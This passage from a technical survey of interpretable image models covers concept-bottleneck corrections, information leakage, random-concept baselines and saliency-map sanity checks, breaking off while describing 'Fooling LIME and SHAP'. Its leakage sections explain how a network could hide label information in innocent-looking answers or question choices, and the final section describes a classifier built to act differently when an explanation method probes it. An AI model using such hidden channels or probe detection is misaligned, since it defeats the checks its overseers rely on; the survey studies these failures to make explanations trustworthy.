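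Koh and colleagues found that correcting a model's intermediate answers often improves its final prediction. On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten clinical signs cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 3. On bird images, they corrected related attributes together, so that one correction supplied the complete wing colour. They picked the groups at random and needed several corrections to produce a large gain.

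The gain from corrections depended on details that cannot be seen from a model's ordinary accuracy. Models whose final stage had been trained on true concept values gained most. Corrections made one jointly trained x-ray model slightly worse, because its training had put too little weight on getting the concepts right. Corrections also helped less when a weighted sum replaced the x-ray model's small final network, though the two versions had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

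They also asked whether it would help to pick the concept with the highest expected information gain, which amounts to using IP to choose corrections. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a rule of this kind. If the model gives concept i a probability ĉ of being present, the rule scores the concept by

H(ŷ) − [ĉ H(ŷ if present) + (1 − ĉ) H(ŷ if absent)]

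where H(ŷ) is the entropy of the model's current label probabilities. The results were mixed. On bird models with sequential or joint training, the rule did worse than random choice. In synthetic data it did worse than random when every label had its own distinctive concepts, but when ten labels shared similar concepts it beat every other rule that a real user could apply. A simpler rule, correcting the concept whose probability is nearest to one-half, did well on birds. It halved the error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order.

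Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the weighted sum with a few shallow decision trees trained to imitate it. The trees pick out combinations of concepts for a user to check. On a version of the bird data in which the backgrounds change between training and testing, the trees began about 4 points less accurate than the weighted sum, but after seven corrections they matched the accuracy that the sum reached after 30. But one correction to the trees can cover three concepts, so seven corrections may involve as many as 21.

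### What a correction gives away

The bird data make corrections look more effective than they are. The "true" attributes are majority votes for each species, so every correction gives the model information about the species, even when the photograph doesn't show the attribute. When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error fell to zero on the bird data but was still about 29% on a collection of skin-disease photographs.

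Shin and colleagues also found that a correction that looks reasonable can make predictions worse. Researchers often enter "no" for an attribute that is not visible in a photograph. When they did this for photographs on which the model had predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern still has black wings when the photograph hides them, so entering "no" for black wings counts as evidence against the right species.

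Cagliyan revealed the answer more directly, by adding the top-ranked concept of the correct class to a caption of the image. Accuracy on the 20 most confused classes rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points. This shows that the classifier responds to the added words, but not that a user could achieve the same improvement, because the user would have to know the class already.

Better experiments include a control. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the score of every concept labelled as present in a model with about five effective concepts per decision. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%, with 41% of the errors corrected and 2.7% of the correct predictions made wrong. The paper then shuffled the pairing of concept labels and scores, and concluded that the benefit depends on the correct pairing. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar check. Suppressing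 wrongly active concepts fixed 19% more errors than in a label-free CBM, while suppressing random concepts barely changed the model's confidence.

Other results from 2026 are less consistent. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracy that rises with every corrected group of bird attributes. *SL-CBM* (2026) compared three models on the same birds and found that its own improved with corrections while the other two got worse. It is hard to say which model responds best to corrections, because one paper makes them by replacing values, another by adding to them and a third by subtracting from them.

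The size of the improvement is also a poor target to maximise, because a model that already gets every concept right gains nothing from an oracle, while a model with poor concept detectors and a good final stage can gain a lot. Accuracy after correction is a fairer basis for comparison. It is still optimistic, because an oracle checks every concept it is asked to check, whereas some participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) never corrected a concept.

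### Correcting an answer in an adaptive chain

A CBM scores the same concepts whatever the user changes, but in a query chain, one corrected answer can change every later question. In the earlier example of four birds, A has a crest, a yellow belly and a hooked beak, B has only the crest, C has only the yellow belly, and D has none of these.

Suppose the photograph shows C, but the answering network wrongly reports a crest. A and B remain, and IP happens to ask about the beak. The answer is no, so IP concludes that the bird is B. A user then changes the crest answer to "no". If the program keeps its original two questions, C and D remain equally likely. If it continues from the corrected answer, it asks about the belly and identifies C.

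Letting the program continue is more useful, but it makes the experiment harder to interpret because the program gets an extra answer as well as a correction. A fair test would need a control in which the program asks one more question without a correction. Researchers would also have to report where in the chain the error occurred, since an early mistake can misdirect more questions than a late one.

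Neither the 2022 experiments of Chattopadhyay and colleagues nor the main experiments of the 2023 paper included such a test. The closest result is the same group's 2024 run on birds with error-free answers, which is like correcting the whole chain from the start. That run needed about half as many questions as the 2022 run, but the two used different stopping rules, and the annotations contain the same majority votes that make corrections on birds look so effective. The result also does not show how much a single correction helps, which matters more in practice because a user who has to answer every question has little need for the network.

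### A formal definition

All of these measures assume some idea of what interpretability is. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, tried to define it. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

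In other words, translating the model's conclusion gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user reason from there. In their example, a model receives two numbers that stand for "is a one" and "is red" and returns a number that stands for "is even". Given a zero that isn't red, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A user told "not a one, not red" also concludes that the digit is even.

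The definition makes interpretability relative to a user and a matter of degree, because the routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. It is also almost impossible to check directly. A picture of 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It doesn't, but it is still far too many to check.)

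Barbiero and colleagues prove that a shorter check is possible only if the label depends on a smaller set of concepts that keeps all the relevant information and has a sound translation. The information requirement is essentially the sufficiency assumption behind IP. With such a set, one check covers every input with the same concept values. But even a smaller set may be far too large. The usual bird CBM has 112 yes-or-no concepts, which allow 2¹¹² combinations, more than the 100 pixels do. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also recommend building the final stage from simple steps that each use only a few concepts.

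A model can satisfy the definition and still mislead people. Suppose the concept named "one" is active for zeros and the concept named "zero" is active for ones. If the final stage has the same swap, every prediction is correct, and a translation that reverses the names makes the two routes agree. A user who trusts the names would be wrong about every digit. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that something outside the definition, such as training on labelled concepts, has to determine the names.

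The larger difficulty is h, because applying the definition requires knowing what the user would conclude from each set of concepts. Usually only a study with people can establish that, unless the task's correct rule is known in advance.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built two such tasks in *Measuring What Matters*. They had reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 used the bird photographs, which have noisy and missing annotations and no clear practical use. In their own data, they chose the rule that determines the label from the concepts, so they could trace each failure to its cause.

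The first task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents, by nine body parts. An ordinary black-box model reached 88% accuracy. A CBM trained on exactly the concepts in the rule reached 84.5% at first and 92.0% after an oracle corrected it.

The outcome changed when Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM with a realistic list of concepts. The robots had ten types of feet, but the training data contained only six, so this CBM had one concept for each of those six. Even with every concept corrected, its accuracy stayed about 2 points below the black box's. It was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others, because correcting the listed concepts can't add the missing ones.

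When CLIP had labelled the concepts automatically, correcting every concept prediction lowered the CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. As a control, the researchers rounded the model's own soft scores to yes or no and fed them back without correcting any errors, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on extra information in the soft scores, which is the leakage that other researchers try to measure with dedicated metrics.

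In the second task, the model checks Sudoku boards. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true, so small errors add up quickly. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept. At an error rate of 3%, 56% do.

Here the model may leave a board to a human when it is unsure, and it has to be right on 99% of the boards it decides. Skirzyński and colleagues measured

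work saved = share of boards decided − average share of concepts a human checked

On sharp images, the black box could decide 2.6% of the boards, compared with 79.8% for the CBM before any human checks. A likely reason is that the CBM learns the 27 conditions separately from the rule that combines them.

### Rankings that change with the measure

The robot task also shows how much a ranking depends on the person making the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared the CBM with three variants that pass some information from the image to the label outside the named concepts. CEM gives each concept a learned vector, ProbCBM gives each concept a probability distribution, and ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together. All four models used the concepts in the rule. The simulated expert was right about each concept 80% of the time.

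| Accuracy (%) | No corrections | Up to one, oracle | All, oracle | Up to one, expert | All, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 84.4 | 85.4 |

ECBM is the most accurate model without corrections, but the plain CBM is the most accurate when an oracle makes them. ECBM gets worse after one perfect correction but better after all of them, so a researcher who tested only one budget could conclude either that corrections help it or that they hurt it. When the fallible expert makes the corrections, the CBM's accuracy peaks after the first one and then falls, probably because the expert starts to overrule detectors that were right.

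Describing the corrector also requires more than its average accuracy. The language model and the simulated expert were both right about 80% of the time, but the language model recovered 11% of the gain that an oracle would have given the CBM, while the simulated expert recovered 42%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

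On the Sudoku boards, the two measures of automation gave different results. When a human checked every concept on the boards that ProbCBM had deferred, the share of boards decided rose from 79.5% to 92.9%, but work saved rose by only one point because the checking took nearly as much work as it saved.

A developer who compares models by their accuracy before correction can end up choosing the one that improves least when corrected. Skirzyński and colleagues stopped one robot CBM from counting knees as evidence against a type, a restriction that a designer might reasonably choose because both types can have knees. The model became more accurate, since its knee detector had been performing at around chance. But a full set of perfect corrections then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model, which ended up more accurate.

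## Controlled tests of whether the answers mean what the questions say

A score can be right about its concept every time and still mislead the reader. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a Great Crested Flycatcher or a Tropical Kingbird, which both have yellow bellies, and a network scores "yellow belly" at 0.9 for every flycatcher and 0.8 for every kingbird. Both scores correctly mean "yes". The true answer gives no information about which of the two species is in the photograph, but the score gives one full bit, because a classifier can separate them with a threshold of 0.85. A user who saw this score in an explanation would think the classifier had used belly colour to tell the species apart, which is impossible because both bellies are yellow.

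This extra information is called leakage. It is the strongest technical objection to interpretability by design because the classifier still computes the label from the concept scores alone, as the formal guarantee requires, but the scores no longer match the concepts they are named after. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a user confirmed a kingbird's yellow belly using Koh and colleagues' percentile method, the new score would be about 0.9, and the model would change a correct prediction to "flycatcher".

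### Leakage about the label and about other concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formula for each kind of leakage. Let C_i be the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i the model's score for it, and Y the label. The score leaks information about the label if

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

and about another concept C_j if

I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

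In the flycatcher example, the score leaks information about the label. A score can also leak information about another concept. Suppose crests and belly colour are unrelated in a collection, but the belly score is slightly higher for birds with crests. A reader would then attribute evidence from the crest to the belly, and correcting the belly score would erase that evidence.

These inequalities can miss a leak. If a network misjudges many bellies, its score might lose 0.5 bits of genuine information about the species and gain 0.4 bits from elsewhere, so the total would fall even though the score leaks. A safer measure is how much the scores reveal about the species once the true concepts are known.

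The result also depends on which labels count as the truth. Saralajew and Pastor found that individual annotations agree with majority votes 82% of the time. Suppose that rate holds for an attribute that half the bird species have, and that a network answers by recognising the species. Its answer then carries 1 bit of information about the species. Nothing leaks if the majority-vote label counts as the truth, because that label also carries 1 bit, but 0.68 bits leak if the truth is the annotation of the individual photograph, which carries only 0.32 bits.

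### Training on shuffled concepts

Concern about leakage dates from 2021. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, the saliency maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* suggested that even an accurate concept score can depend on features that are not part of the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed, without such maps, that soft scores let the final classifier use information about other concepts or the label.

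A simple control can test whether a model relies on what its concepts mean. The experimenter shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that each photograph gets another photograph's list. The labels keep their frequencies and usual combinations but contain no information about the image. A model that relies on the concepts' meanings should then do no better than chance.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports this test for four models on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. Two of them, the latent class and stochastic CBMs, also model how concepts occur together.

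| Model | Accuracy after training on shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 1.0% |
| Latent class CBM | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% |

Label-free CBM was as accurate with meaningless concepts as with the right ones, which gave 64.8%. A likely reason is that it passes soft scores to its final layer. When the labels are random, a network can do no better than predict each concept's overall frequency for every image. Converted to hard answers, these predictions are the same for every image. The soft scores still vary slightly between images, and label-free CBM rescales each score to a common spread before the final layer, which would magnify even tiny variations.

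The test shows what a design allows, but a normally trained model may not do all of it. Label-free CBM also has a filter that discards concepts its network cannot predict. The experimenters had to switch it off because it would have removed every shuffled concept, so a developer who shuffled the concepts by accident would have noticed. However, there is also evidence of leakage with the right labels. Setting 50 concepts to their labelled values lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 64.8% to 61.2%, while the latent class model's rose from 65.5% to 67.5%.

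### Why random concepts score so well

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, explain mathematically why meaningless concepts reduce accuracy so little. They credit the original observation to a 2023 study, in which randomly chosen concepts approached the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the lists grew longer.

In most recent CBMs, a backbone turns the image into a vector z of d numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose a program draws the weights at random, so that no score means anything. Let f(z) = w·z + b be any linear classifier that reads the backbone directly. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier on k random scores can imitate f with an expected squared error of at most

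λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of z in any direction. With d = 512, the bound falls to half its starting value at 256 random concepts and to zero at 512. The reason is ordinary algebra: 512 independent equations determine 512 unknowns, so the final layer can undo the random mixing.

Even fewer random scores may be enough. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out that a backbone's vectors usually vary in far fewer than d independent ways. If the vectors lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random scores can reconstruct them exactly. In the paper's CIFAR-100 tests, meaningful concepts from several sources did only marginally better than the same number of random scores.

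Rounding each soft score to yes or no breaks the exact equations, but a large number of random yes-or-no answers can still locate a vector approximately, so rounding weakens the effect without ruling it out.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting how many concepts the final layer may use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

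NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1[W_ij ≠ 0]

where C is the number of classes, W_ij is the weight of concept j for class i, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can inspect five concepts without much effort. Their own model, VLG-CBM, learns its concepts from an object detector that marks where each one appears in the training photographs. Concepts that the detector never finds drop out, which removes non-visual entries such as "loud music".

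| Accuracy (%) at an NEC of 5 | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP backbone | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP backbone | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP backbone | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 backbone | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| Birds, CLIP backbone | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 backbone | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

The limit separates random concepts from meaningful ones in most rows, but in the last row random concepts beat label-free CBM by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. Srivastava and colleagues do not explain this result. The most likely cause is that the ResNet-18 backbone had already learned to tell bird species apart, so even a few random mixtures of its features are enough to classify them. If so, a low NEC limits leakage only when the backbone has not already learned the labels.

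The measure also counts weights for each class separately. With 200 species and five weights each, the final layer has 1,000 weights, enough to use all 512 random scores in the bird experiment. Explaining why the model chose the flycatcher over the kingbird may require ten scores, and explaining why it chose the flycatcher over the other 198 species may require nearly all of them.

Limiting the NEC has a clearer benefit for short explanations. Papers often list only the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether such lists are complete on the bird data by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, compared with 49%, 81% and 98% for three models trained without the limit. In those three models, concepts missing from a top-five list often determine the prediction.

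### How far query chains escape

A hard answer carries at most 1 bit. This rules out the flycatcher example, since 0.9 and 0.8 both become "yes". But the average bird chain has 14.7 answers, so it can carry up to 14.7 bits, and identifying one of 200 equally common species takes only 7.64 bits. A network could number the species in binary and give the eight digits as its answers to eight fixed questions. "Yes" to "Is the belly yellow?" would then mean only that the first digit is 1. The chain would still look ordinary, and the classifier would be right every time.

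The IP rule does not prevent this. The main protection is that developers train the answering network separately on attribute labels, or use a ready-made one such as CLIP, so mistakes about the species never train it to hide species information in its answers. The hard CBM in the shuffled-concept test gives some reassurance that spare capacity can go unused. It had 892 yes-or-no concepts, when naming one of 100 categories takes only 6.6 bits, yet it did no better than chance.

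Learning the questions from data brings back some of the risk of leakage. Kolek and colleagues kept CLIP fixed when they did this, but some of the 300,000 candidate phrases will separate the labels for reasons that have little to do with their meaning. Searches that began with random phrases ended within 5 percentage points of searches that began with phrases a language model had written for the task. This is consistent with that concern, but also with training having replaced the bad phrases with good ones, which would be harmless. Their method of rescaling CLIP's scores also leaks a little information between concepts, because each answer depends on how well the other phrases fit the photograph.

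The choice of question could be another channel. In IP, the querier sees only the earlier answers, so anyone who knows those answers can work out which question comes next. If S_k stands for the first k questions and answers, then

I(q_{k+1}; Y | S_k) = 0

and the choice of question reveals nothing new about the label.

A selector with access to the whole photograph has no such restriction. Choosing one of 312 questions can convey up to log₂ 312 = 8.29 bits, more than the 7.64 needed to identify the species. The selector could reserve one question for each species, so that its choice would identify the species whatever the answer. If it picks ten questions, the choice can convey about 61 bits, while the ten yes-or-no answers convey at most 10.

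Neural Concept Verifier and the sparse-coding version of IP are both selectors of this kind. The sparse-coding version chooses by a fixed geometric rule that ignores the labels, so it is unlikely to have learned a code. A selector trained to raise accuracy would be more likely to learn one.

### Wrong answers are a different problem

In the jellyfish example of Kolek and colleagues, CLIP wrongly answered "yes" to "anemone". If the only candidates are a jellyfish and a sea anemone, the true answer provides a full bit of information, but CLIP's answer provided none. The answer in the flycatcher example, by contrast, was true but carried too much information.

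The same answer can have both faults. If CLIP's answer to "anemone" is "yes" for most soft-bodied sea creatures, it also helps to distinguish a jellyfish from a lizard, which the true answer would not do. The classifier learns to treat "anemone" as "sea creature with tentacles", and its accuracy hardly suffers, but a reader who takes the word literally will misunderstand the answer.

Checking answers against reliable labels exposes errors but not leaks, because a leaking score can still match every label. Reliable labels are also scarce. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets most used in papers on concept models and marked six as having concept labels with annotator errors or uncertainty.

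### Concept layers fitted after training

Some developers freeze a trained black-box model and fit a small concept layer and classifier on top. The task's images seldom have concept labels, so they take the labels from either another image collection or a model such as CLIP. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both sources on Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects with known shapes, colours and textures.

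Each concept layer was scored with two classifiers. One learned to predict classes from the concept scores in the usual way. The other applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, such as "red", "striped" and "square" into "red striped square". This second classifier can succeed only if each score measures the concept it is named after. There are 36 classes, so random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

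| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right (%) | Learned classifier (%) | Correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned classifier is nearly perfect in every row because it adapts to whatever the scores measure. Reporting only this accuracy would make all six concept layers look equally good. Grounding DINO, the object detector that VLG-CBM uses, gives the most extreme result. It rarely detected the concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any given picture, so a detector that marks nearly every concept as absent is usually right about individual concepts but almost useless for identifying the object.

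The row with random errors shows that noise alone does little harm. Let c(x) be the true concept value, c̃(x) the label used in training, and f(x) the backbone's output. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the layer still learns the right concept if

E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) f(x)] = 0

that is, if the labelling errors are unrelated to the backbone's features. Random mistakes tend to cancel out. A labeller that says "boat" whenever it detects water makes the same mistake every time, and the layer learns to detect water.

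They suggest ranking labellers by the average correlation between errors and features, with the lowest ranked best. Grounding DINO comes first at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, even though Grounding DINO did by far the worst under the correct rule. The ranking is therefore a poor guide on its own. The test is also hard for these labellers, which learned from natural photographs but had to label geometric shapes on a white background. Their errors may be less extreme on real photographs.

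When the concept labels come from another image collection, a developer can estimate the risk that the concepts won't carry over, even without concept labels for the task. The developer trains a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart. The more easily it does this, the higher the risk. Across the four collections in the Elements experiment, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors.

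### What the remedies cost

Hard answers are the simplest remedy. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a CBM with hard answers was less accurate than one with soft answers by 0.3 points on birds, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. These losses are much smaller than the 7 points Kolek and colleagues found on birds and CIFAR-100. One probable reason is that the network in the newer experiments learned to predict the concepts, whereas Kolek and colleagues applied a single crude threshold to CLIP's scores.

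The latent class model also gives hard answers, and it beat the soft CBM on all three tasks, by 4.8 points on birds and by less than 2 on the others. It first assigns an image to one of up to 200 groups, each with a typical combination of concepts, and uses the group to help predict every concept. The gain on birds needs some caution, because the model may partly be recognising the kind of bird first and deriving its answers from that. Because of the majority votes, grouping images by attributes comes close to grouping them by species. One group consisted of all-black birds, and more than half of its members were Brewer's Blackbirds.

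A more direct remedy penalises leakage during training. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that an ordinary CBM requires each score to contain its concept but never forbids it from containing anything else. They add a penalty on

I(Z_j; X | C_j)

the information that score Z_j holds about the image X beyond the true concept C_j. For yes-or-no concepts, this amounts to pulling every "yes" towards the value 3 and every "no" towards −3. Applied to the opening example, it would pull the flycatcher's score and the kingbird's together.

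To measure leakage, they left some known factors off the concept list and tested whether the scores revealed them. The table reports leakage as the percentage of the uncertainty about a hidden factor that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. MPI3D and Shapes3D are collections of images built from a few known factors, such as shape, colour and position. The label in both is the object's shape.

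| Penalty | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | Birds leakage | Birds accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CBM) | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Low | 10.7 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 46.0 | 0.2 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| High | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The MPI3D result is the strongest evidence of leakage in these experiments. A model with a strict penalty reached only about 25% accuracy from the listed concepts, and two other models that pass hard answers to the classifier did no better. The ordinary CBM reached 99.9%, so most of its accuracy came from information outside those concepts.

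On birds, the strictest penalty reduced accuracy by 4 points and lowered leakage from 3.8% to 2.4%, a small drop given that runs varied by about 1 point. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied images.

The measure can also understate leakage. On Shapes3D, the low penalty reduced measured leakage to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%, even though the concepts alone support only about 30%. The scores must still have encoded the label, shape, which the measure missed because it tests only for the hidden factors.

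Leakage can occur even when it doesn't help the model. Orientation in Shapes3D images has no bearing on the label, but the ordinary CBM's scores still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about it. All three penalty levels reduced this figure to zero.

Captions are a third way to limit the information that reaches the classifier. In Cagliyan's method, a frozen vision-language model writes several captions for each image, a program deletes the names of classes and broader categories, and a separate text classifier predicts the label from what remains. The classifier never sees the image, and its training cannot influence the captions. Accuracy was 76.9% on birds, 81.1% on CIFAR-100 and 73.9% on ImageNet, roughly 10 points below the best image-based concept models on each. On food photographs, captions did slightly better than the best of those models. The backbones differ, so these comparisons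 only roughly measure the caption bottleneck's effect on accuracy.

Cagliyan describes the design as "leakage-free by construction", but the paper reports no test of this. Separate training removes the incentive to hide the label in the text but not the capacity to do so, since a caption can hold hundreds of bits and the captioning model selects what to mention after processing the whole image. A model that recognises a Northern Cardinal may describe a crest that the photograph does not show, and deleting the word "cardinal" would not remove that clue.

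### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but argues that trying to eliminate it is a mistake, because concept lists in practice are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal features omits scales, for example, a model has to get that information from somewhere else to recognise reptiles accurately.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part that an intervention changes and a remainder, and let R be all the remainders together. The remainders must hold the label information that the concepts lack:

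I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The information about each named concept must also stay in the part that an intervention changes, so that correcting the concept has its proper effect. To encourage both, the training loss includes a penalty for errors in the predicted label after every concept is replaced with its true value.

His main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. It identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the restricted model, and it improved more when users corrected those predictions. The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. For an average species, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the restricted model trained from different random starts. Without the added penalty, the classifier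 shared only 2.0 with the restricted model.

This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that the explanation is adequate. The leaky model's accuracy was 25.7 points higher, so it was right and the restricted model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. In many of those cases the unnamed units probably accounted for the correct answer, and the list of concepts would not show that. The overlap in the largest weights does not rule this out, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

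Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. This seems to confuse the model's prediction with the correct answer, since the named concepts fully determine what a leak-free model predicts even when they are not enough to determine the correct species. He also sets aside the worry that leaked information includes shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by its background, arguing that all neural networks have this problem. But finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to want a readable model, and leakage hides them under the names of harmless concepts.

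His case is strongest when the extra information is kept separate from the named concepts. In the 522-unit model, a user can at least measure how much of a prediction came from the unnamed units, but they can't do this for information that leaks into the "yellow belly" score. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar design for future work, with one extra variable for whatever the concepts miss and a strict penalty on all the others.

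## Comparisons with explanations of trained black boxes

A concept model that leaks still computes its label from the scores it shows the user. A post hoc explanation has no such tie to the prediction, because a separate procedure produces it afterward. Rudin concludes that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation departs from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has reason to distrust both the explanation and the model.

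An explanation can closely match a model's outputs while describing a different calculation. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a secret model that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS's scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race could match the scores of a model that doesn't.

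### Whether partial faithfulness is enough

Rudin's argument works against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker against narrower statements. "You would have qualified for the loan with $1,000 less debt" is either true or false of a model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Likewise, a gradient gives the exact rate at which the output changes at one point. Such statements are incomplete but can still be accurate. Rudin's objection to the loan example is instead that the numerically smallest change may not be the easiest for a particular applicant.

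How much an explanation's incompleteness matters depends on its purpose. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) consider simplified models useful for teaching professionals to predict what a complex system will decide and how it might fail. A partly faithful explanation can also be enough to find a fault. Rudin mentions a network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some x-rays, and concedes that even an explanation of a black box would have revealed the problem. If explanations revealed such a shortcut in only one image in ten, independently across images, a developer who inspected 50 images would still have a 99.5% chance of seeing it at least once.

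Showing that a model has no such fault is much harder, because a method may miss the same thing every time. The strongest evidence against post hoc methods concerns such systematic failures.

### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the weak requirement that the explanation of a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

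Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. So did the maps of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's. The maps from both guided methods look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

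The signs of the integrated gradients scores became scrambled almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's top layers, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But when they ignored the signs, as many heatmaps do, the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

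Later work found that this problem does not affect every saliency method and can be reduced in some that have it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the explanations from DeepLift SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, change when the network's weights are randomized. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two methods that had preserved the outline of the input even with random weights, and the modification removed most of that outline.

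Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence, however. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and drew noise would also pass. The same caution applies to models that are interpretable by design. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image classifier of this kind. HiT's maps changed a great deal, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result rules out an edge detector, but it can't establish that the regions are what the model sees, since plain gradients pass the same test.

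### Hiding a biased rule from LIME and SHAP

LIME explains a prediction by making altered copies of the input, running the black box on each, and fitting a weighted sum to the outputs, with closer copies counting for more. KernelSHAP does much the same, but it replaces random subsets of features with values from other data and weights the copies so that the result approximates Shapley values. Both methods therefore depend on how the black box responds to artificial inputs.

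Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this dependence. They built a classifier with two branches:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

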